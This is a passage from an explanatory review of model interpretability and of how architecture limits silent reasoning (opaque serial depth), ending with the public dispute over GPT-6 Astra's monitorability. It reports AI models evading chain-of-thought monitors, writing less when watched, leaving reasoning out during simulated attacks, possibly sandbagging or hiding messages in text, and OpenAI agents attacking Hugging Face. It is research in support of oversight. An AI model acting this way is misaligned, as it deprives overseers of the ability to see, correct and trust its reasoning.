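- Rewriting the geographic expert's output direction lowered the probability of geographic words by 45.8% and left control prompts unchanged.

The rewriting test provides the most direct evidence about a single expert. Steering changes the position that the router compares with every centroid in the layer, so other experts may contribute to the effect. Steering towards two topics in the same layer can also weaken the effect. Steering towards words about time raised their probability by 567%, but only by 41% when the researchers also steered towards geographic words in that layer. The random control for blocking is weak because the router uses at most 12 of the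 1,024 experts in a layer, and blocking an unused expert changes nothing.

Steering also worked in a model with an ordinary linear router, so it does not require centroids. Raising the score of a geographic expert in this model increased the probability of geographic words by 293%. In the same comparison, steering the centroid model towards words about time increased their probability by 107%. Because the word categories differ, we can't tell from these figures which router gives more control. The linear model also had slightly better perplexity, 32.8 against 33.9 and 34.6 for two centroid models.

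Ternovtsii and Bilak argue that the centroids make experts easier to find. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because a linear router also has a vector $w_i$ for each expert:

$$w_i \cdot x = \|w_i\|\,\|x\|\cos(w_i, x)$$

For a given token, $\|x\|$ is the same for every expert, so linear and cosine rankings can differ only because the expert vectors have different lengths. If two vectors have lengths of 1 and 3 and cosines of 0.8 and 0.3, the cosine router ranks the first expert higher, while the linear router ranks the second higher because 3 × 0.3 is greater than 1 × 0.8. An inspector can calculate both the length and the cosine that make up a linear score.

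### Cosine and linear routing under the same training

A larger study compares the two routers. In *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026), Ternovtsii and Bilak trained models with 256 ordinary experts per layer. Their largest model has 559 million parameters, but they ran the matched comparison at 295 million, with three random seeds per setting. All models used a loss that penalises sending too few or too many tokens to an expert. Training began with either one or two experts per token and later switched to four.

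| Measure | Linear, starting with one | Cosine, starting with one | Linear, starting with two | Cosine, starting with two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 12.45 | 12.57 | 12.57 | 12.52 |
| External purity | 0.361 | 0.362 | 0.325 | 0.326 |
| Internal cohesion | 0.250 | 0.232 | 0.240 | 0.219 |
| Vocabulary entropy | 0.366 | 0.330 | 0.416 | 0.384 |

The paper defines purity and cohesion in almost the same way. Both use a separate model to measure how similar in meaning an expert's typical tokens are. An expert with lower vocabulary entropy processes a narrower range of tokens.

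Ternovtsii and Bilak conclude that the training recipe, not the router, determines how experts specialise. The purity results support this, but cohesion changes more with the router than with the starting number of experts, and entropy depends on both. The safer conclusion is that neither router is consistently better. Three language models also rated the coherence of 2,041 experts, and their ratings did not differ significantly between routers. The models classified 44–54% of the experts as specialising in syntax, such as punctuation or suffixes, and only 18–37% as specialising in meaning.

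A choice of expert can be traceable and still be hard to understand. In one sentence about a film, the cosine router sent "December" mainly to an expert for month names, but it also sent "positive" there, with a weight of 0.19. The similarity score shows that the model placed "positive" near that expert's vector, but not why.

### What makes the layer easier to read

There is only weak evidence that the routing rule makes experts easier to interpret. Replacing linear with cosine routing did not reliably improve specialisation, and MoE-X's router contributed much less than its use of ReLU.

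More experts may make a layer more readable, but not in every design. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) found that in image classifiers, removing one expert affected fewer classes when the layer had more experts. Yet Monet, with by far the most experts, scored below a plain dense model on chess. Yang and colleagues suspect that its experts cannot act independently because they share parts. The low score does not settle whether Monet's assembled experts are readable, because Yang and colleagues scored neurons weighted by the router, whereas Park and colleagues interpret whole experts. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that very large numbers of experts make training prone to uneven routing and unused experts.

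Making experts smaller reduces what each one computes but does not guarantee that each has a single meaning, as the rank-one experts show. The effect of the training loss is harder to judge, because Monet changes the loss, the number of experts and their structure all at once, so comparing it with dense models cannot separate their effects. The evidence is strongest that sparse neuron activity inside a wide layer helps make experts readable, though it comes mainly from small chess models.

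### Sparse weights instead of experts

Designers can also try to make models readable without expert layers. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They then removed everything a model did not need for a simple task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with similar pretraining loss, and disabling them severely impaired performance on the task.

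Gao and colleagues found that sparser weights made models of a given size less capable. Larger models improved the trade-off between capability and interpretability, but keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters remained difficult. In a post about the work, the team at OpenAI calls such models extremely expensive to train and run, and considers it unlikely that anyone will pretrain frontier models this way. The team also trained linear maps, called bridges, that connect a sparse model to an existing dense one.

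Researchers disagree about how much the circuits explain. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results but presents evidence that the small circuits do not reflect what the full model computes. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of individual nonzero weights have an identifiable role, far more than in dense models.

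### The gap to deployed models

None of these studies trained a model near the size of those in wide use. The largest Monet has 4.1 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has almost 700 times as many. Training was also short, with Monet trained on 100 billion tokens, compared with five trillion for the public version of OLMoE. It is therefore unknown whether Monet's loss of one to three benchmark points would shrink or grow in a larger model with longer training.

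Developers can add a removable part to an existing model with less compute. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adds experts to Qwen3.5, Intern-S2 and Gemma 4 and moves hazardous knowledge into them, so that they can be deleted. In Qwen3.5, deleting the biology experts lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge from 80.8% to 32.4%, and MMLU accuracy from 80.1% to 77.2%. The method makes one chosen subject easier to control, but an inspector still has to work out what the original experts do.

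## How much reasoning each design can do without writing it down

Probes, dictionaries and expert labels all require access to a model's internals. A simpler way to check a reasoning model is to read its chain of thought, the text it writes before its answer. Developers also use other language models to read this text and catch misbehaviour. This works only if the reasoning that matters appears in the text. The architecture limits how much a model can compute before it has to write something down.

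### Why a transformer has to write down long reasoning

In a transformer, information moves up from layer to layer and forward from earlier tokens to later ones, but never down. Layer 41 can use a result from layer 40, at the same token or any later one, but layer 5 cannot. To get the result back to layer 5, the model has to write a token, which then enters at the bottom layer.

A model with 60 layers can run at most 60 layers in a row before it writes a token. A longer prompt lets it do more work in parallel but doesn't lengthen this chain. Suppose a task takes 300 steps, each step needs the result of the one before, and one layer can do one step. The model then needs at least five passes, so it has to write intermediate results into its text at least four times.

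Sheffield and colleagues, writing at the safety organisation Redwood Research, argue that this helps monitors catch some of the most worrying behaviours. For example, starting an unauthorised deployment inside an AI company seems to require a plan that the model develops and revises over many steps. The researchers expect a model that can't develop such a plan silently to reveal some of it in its text.

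There is some evidence for this. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) cites experiments in which models that needed a chain of thought for a task struggled to hide their behaviour from a monitor. Investigators also relied on chains of thought to study the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, who led Redwood's investigation, wrote that it would have been much harder without them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026).

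### Counting the steps

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation between two points that people can read. To calculate it, Brown-Cohen and colleagues break the model down into simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Complexity theorists call the resulting diagram a circuit, which is different from the circuits of interpretability research. Text tokens normally count as readable and hidden vectors do not. For the function $f$ that the model computes between readable points, the depth is

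$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\;\max_{P \text{ in } C}\;\text{length}(P)$$

where $C$ is any circuit of reasonable size that computes $f$, and $P$ is any path through it. The limit on size rules out a giant table that lists the answer to every possible input. Because of the minimum, the depth depends on how few steps the computation could take with unlimited parallel hardware, and the way the software actually runs the model makes no difference.

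Adding $n$ numbers takes $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ steps, because they can be added in pairs, then in pairs of pairs, and so on. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

- The first hidden layer multiplies and applies ReLU, which takes 2 steps.
- The second multiplies, adds four numbers in two rounds and applies ReLU, which takes 4 steps.
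- The output multiplies and adds four numbers, which takes 3 steps.

The depth is at most 9. Finding the shallowest possible circuit for a real model is usually intractable, so published figures are upper bounds.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave it to the user to decide which points count as readable. Sheffield and colleagues count a point as readable only if the model learned in pretraining to produce human-understandable output there. Developers also must not have added outputs without such a meaning or changed the model to treat the output as another kind of data. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't affect the depth, even if it makes the text illegible. Sheffield and colleagues chose this deliberately so that developers can calculate the measure before they train a model.

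They also count any function of two 32-bit numbers as a single step, which lowers the total. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, they get 1,954 steps, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues get 4,490. Depths are therefore comparable only if they were calculated with the same method.

### Attention and general recurrent networks

For a model with $L$ layers, $T$ tokens and vectors of width $D$, Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive these bounds, up to a constant factor:

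$$\text{attention: } L(\log T + \log D) \qquad\qquad \text{recurrent network: } (L+T)\log D$$

Each attention layer contains sums over the tokens and over the width, and a path crosses $L$ such layers. In a recurrent network, a path can also move from one token's state to the next, which adds as many as $T$ moves for $T$ tokens. With 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and $2^{20}$ tokens (about a million), the estimated path length is 1,920 for the attention network and about 12.6 million for the recurrent network.

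Sheffield and colleagues also give an approximation for a standard transformer that includes the constants:

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17)$$

Here $d$ is the width and $S$ is the number of tokens. For the same model, each layer takes $4 \times 12 + 20 + 17 = 85$ steps, so 60 layers take 5,100. Of the 85 steps, three sums over the width take 36 in total, the sum over tokens takes 20, a sum over 16,384 feed-forward neurons takes 14, a sum over the 128 dimensions of an attention head takes 7, and everything else takes 8.

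The number of layers affects the depth most. Doubling the layers doubles the depth to 10,200 steps, while doubling the width adds 240 steps and doubling the text length adds 60.

### Why Mamba stays shallow

Mamba updates its state one token at a time, but it can combine the updates before computing the state, so its depth does not grow in proportion to the length of the text.

Suppose the state is a single number $h$ and each token changes it to $ah + b$. The pair $(a, b)$ describes the update completely. Applying $(a_1, b_1)$ and then $(a_2, b_2)$ gives

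$$a_2(a_1h + b_1) + b_2 = (a_1a_2)\,h + (a_2b_1 + b_2)$$

which is again a single update, with the pair $(a_1a_2,\; a_2b_1+b_2)$. For example, (0.5, 1) followed by (0.8, 2) is the same as (0.4, 2.8). Starting from 10, the two separate updates give 6 and then 6.8, and the combined update gives $0.4 \times 10 + 2.8 = 6.8$.

The order of the updates matters, but their grouping does not, so neighbouring pairs can be combined in parallel. Take eight tokens that all have the update (0.5, 1):

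1. Combining neighbours turns eight updates into four, each (0.25, 1.5).
2. Combining those gives two, each (0.0625, 1.875).
3. Combining those gives one, about (0.0039, 1.9922).

If the state starts at 0, it ends at 1.9922, the same value that eight separate updates would give. Three rounds replace eight steps, and 20 rounds are enough for $2^{20}$ tokens, or about a million. Each round takes a multiplication and an addition, so combining that many updates adds about 40 steps per layer.

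This works because $a$ and $b$ depend on the layer's input at each token and not on its state. An older kind of recurrent network applies a nonlinear function to the state itself, as in $h_t = \tanh(wh_{t-1} + x_t)$, so two updates can't be combined into one of the same form. Mamba applies nonlinear functions between one layer's state updates and the next layer's, so each layer has to finish before the next one starts. Its depth therefore grows with the number of layers times the logarithm of the text length, much like a transformer's.

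Most software runs Mamba token by token when it generates text, but this doesn't change the depth, because a shallow computation could reconstruct everything in the state from the text so far. Sheffield and colleagues conclude that Mamba's depth is only moderately higher than that of a comparable transformer.

### DeltaNet, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro

DeltaNet layers can combine their updates in the same way, because the delta rule is linear in the old state. But $a$ and $b$ are now matrices, and multiplying two 128 by 128 matrices takes about eight steps. Twenty rounds add about 160 steps per layer, almost twice the depth of a whole transformer layer in the example above. If DeltaNet layers replaced 45 of that model's 60 attention layers, its depth would rise from 5,100 to roughly 11,000, though a more efficient circuit might need fewer steps.

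Sheffield and colleagues also call DeltaNet's increase moderate. They consider Kimi K3, which uses a relative of Gated DeltaNet in most of its layers, somewhat concerning for monitoring, but probably less so than a model that reached the same depth by adding layers. That seems reasonable, because the extra steps only multiply and add updates, while each added layer can also apply learned nonlinear functions.

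Among the open models measured that have a readable chain of thought, the highest depth was below 17,000. Under current trends, the depth of standard transformers is estimated to grow by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. Switching to DeltaNet layers could therefore raise depth by as much as several years of ordinary growth would, but this increase is tiny compared with the linear bound for general recurrent networks.

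DeepSeek-V4-Pro also has an unusually high depth, though it doesn't use DeltaNet layers. Each of its 61 layers twice runs a procedure that repeatedly normalises a small table of numbers. Each run takes about 100 steps, so together they add about 12,200. But each run processes only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it can't do any dangerous reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues regard this high depth as a flaw in their definition, and suggest making exceptions for such cases or counting larger operations as one step. When they ignored the normalisation, the longest remaining path was 25% shorter.

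### Do experts reduce the depth?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a program that calculates an upper bound on a model's depth from its code. The bound was 4,096 steps for a mixture-of-experts model with 11.4 billion active parameters and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which is dense. They conclude that using experts probably lowers the depth.

However, the two models differ in much more than their experts:

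| | Mixture-of-experts model | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 28 | 48 |
| Width | 2,048 | 3,840 |
| Tokens | 512 | about 128,000 |
| Calculated depth | 4,096 | 11,268 |

The formula that Brown-Cohen and colleagues derived by hand for Gemma can also be applied to a dense model with the expert model's dimensions. Assuming attention heads of 128 dimensions and a feed-forward layer four times as wide as the residual stream, the formula gives the dense model 4,724 steps, 54% of the 8,754 it gives Gemma 3 12B. The program's figures are about 29% higher than those calculated by hand, so it would give the dense model about 6,100 steps. The differences in number of layers, width and text length therefore explain nearly three quarters of the gap between Gemma and the expert model.

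Most of the remaining 2,000 steps could come from normalisation. Gemma normalises the output of each attention and feed-forward layer, as well as the queries and keys. The expert model is described as "vanilla", which suggests that it lacks these extra normalisations. If so, they account for about 1,700 of the steps, leaving few that could be due to the use of experts.

A later comparison with the same program found the opposite. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) report in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* a depth of 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, which uses experts, and 13,750 for the larger, dense Gemma 4 31B. They explain that the program counts the steps needed to sort tokens by expert and put them back in order, which only make the software faster and aren't part of the model's reasoning. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that experts increase the depth either.

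An expert layer should have about the same depth as a dense one, because each expert is a small feed-forward network and the selected experts run in parallel. The router adds a few steps, while narrower experts save a few. A model could still end up shallower if its developers add parameters through experts instead of extra layers, but a dense model with as few layers would be about as shallow.

### Looped and latent-reasoning designs

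Other design changes have a much larger effect. A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times before it writes a token. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a four-layer model that runs layers 2 and 3 three times. Information passes through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, so the model has the depth of an eight-layer model. A model that runs all its layers $k$ times is $k$ times as deep.

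Latent reasoning can increase this depth further. In COCONUT, for example, the model feeds its final hidden vector back into the first layer instead of writing a token. After 1,000 such steps, the 60-layer model from the earlier example would have a depth of 5.1 million instead of 5,100. The depth can also become very large if a model stores hidden vectors in a long-term memory, or if several agents exchange hidden vectors instead of text, because the longest chain then runs through all of these exchanges.

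These figures assume that nobody can read the hidden vectors. Engels and colleagues tested this assumption on DiffusionGemma, a Google model that writes a block of tokens at once and revises it in up to 48 rounds. Each round passes the current tokens and a hidden vector for every position to the next. If the vectors count as unreadable, DiffusionGemma's depth is 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model.

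The vectors are weighted mixtures of token embeddings. Engels and colleagues kept only the contributions of tokens with a probability of at least 3% and replaced the rest with a uniform mixture. The model did as well as before on tests of code, mathematics and science. More than 85% of the remaining tokens were the final token at that position, a final token from nearby, or similar to one of these. If the states between rounds count as readable, the depth falls to 23,571, only 1.1 times that of Gemma 4.

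They also tested monitorability, or how well a monitor can infer from a model's text what influenced its answer or how the model reached it. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 did about equally well. But most of the answers spanned several blocks, and DiffusionGemma writes blocks one after another, as an ordinary model does with tokens, so reasoning inside a single block could still be harder to monitor. In one example, DiffusionGemma wrote the digit 3, used it to calculate later numbers in a sequence and then replaced it with the word "Gold", as the prompt required, so the digit didn't appear in the final text.

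The tests used on DiffusionGemma could also be run on a hybrid of attention and recurrent layers. Comparing the results for a hybrid and a transformer trained on the same data would show whether a moderate increase in depth makes a model harder to monitor in practice.

### What depth doesn't measure

Depth limits how long a model's silent reasoning can be, but doesn't measure how much the model does. A model with 10,000 steps available may use most of them to process grammar and recall facts, and never plan anything. Silent reasoning can also improve without a change in depth. Engels and colleagues cite work in which recent models increasingly combined several facts without writing anything down. Low depth also doesn't prevent harmful actions that need little planning.

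Directly testing what a model can do without a chain of thought would be more relevant than measuring its depth, but the model may not try hard when it has to answer immediately, or it may underperform deliberately. If researchers train it for the test, they may teach it new abilities. They also can't run the test until the model exists, so depth is useful mainly when developers are choosing a design.

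A chain of thought can also mislead a monitor, whatever the model's depth. The model might leave out its real reasons, or use ordinary words as a code. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that transformers can in theory hide information in text in ways no one can detect, and expect that fine-tuning could eventually teach a model to do this.

One test for hidden codes is to paraphrase the model's reasoning and see whether it still performs as well. If the model relied on something other than the ordinary meaning of the words, its performance should drop. But a drop can have harmless causes. Sheffield and colleagues cite a study in which paraphrasing moderately lowered performance, partly because it removed expressions of uncertainty.

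They accept that depth is an imperfect proxy, but argue that it matters more when training discourages visible misbehaviour. A shallow model that still misbehaves has to plan in its text, where a monitor might notice the plan. A deep model could learn to move that plan into its hidden vectors. This prediction is plausible, but their paper doesn't test it. The DiffusionGemma results show that a design can have much greater nominal depth without being harder to monitor in the available tests, at least when its hidden states stay close to words.

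### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

This became a public debate when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Infobae reports that, according to OpenAI's system card (its safety document for the model), Astra is substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought than earlier models were.

Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that OpenAI used more than 13,000 tasks to test whether models can change their chain of thought when told to. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. OpenAI sees this ability as undesirable because a model that controls its visible reasoning could also hide something. Astra sometimes wrote much less when it had information that someone was monitoring its reasoning, and in some successful simulated attacks it wrote no reasoning at all, only commands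 to its tools.

Astra did worse on some safety tests, but in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks it caused about half as many serious warnings about misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability seems to have declined further in a later model. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

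Shortly before Astra's release, the news site The Information reported that part of the model uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Other critics quoted in the article worried less about Astra than about competitors, who might copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

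OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report confused, according to Infobae, but did not deny that the model uses greater depth. Kahn reports that Pachocki and colleagues said they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki also expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. A few days after the release, Raschka (2026) still treated the looped design as a rumour in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*.

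Pachocki's most specific claim is that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Astral Codex Ten explains this defence by arguing that a model that reaches a depth of 180 layers through looping can take no more silent reasoning steps than one with 180 separate layers, and few people objected when developers added layers. The total depth is what matters for monitoring, however a model reaches it.

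This is a good argument against treating every loop as a new kind of danger, but Astra could still be a large increase in depth over recent models. The factor of two compares it with GPT-4, which dates from 2023, rather than with the models just before Astra. Sheffield and colleagues think those models may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as them. At the current rate of growth, even a doubling would normally take three to four years.

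Sheffield and colleagues say it is unclear why Astra is harder to monitor, though they consider the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. More depth could explain why a model writes less while still solving hard tasks. It explains less well why Astra can follow instructions to change its visible reasoning, an ability that may have more to do with training. That ability had grown before Astra, from 1.7% in GPT-5.5 Thinking to 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol. If neither of these models was looped, something other than looping must have started the rise, although the jump to 60.9% in Astra was much larger. To separate the effects of depth and training, researchers would need to compare a looped and an unlooped model with the same training, or at least know the depths of all three models.

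Redwood Research wants companies to publish which architectures they think would make their models harder to monitor, what test results would convince them that such a design is safe to use, and how they weigh monitorability against performance. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies with secret designs report a model's depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, calculating both the same way. Outsiders could then compare Astra with its predecessors without learning how OpenAI built it.
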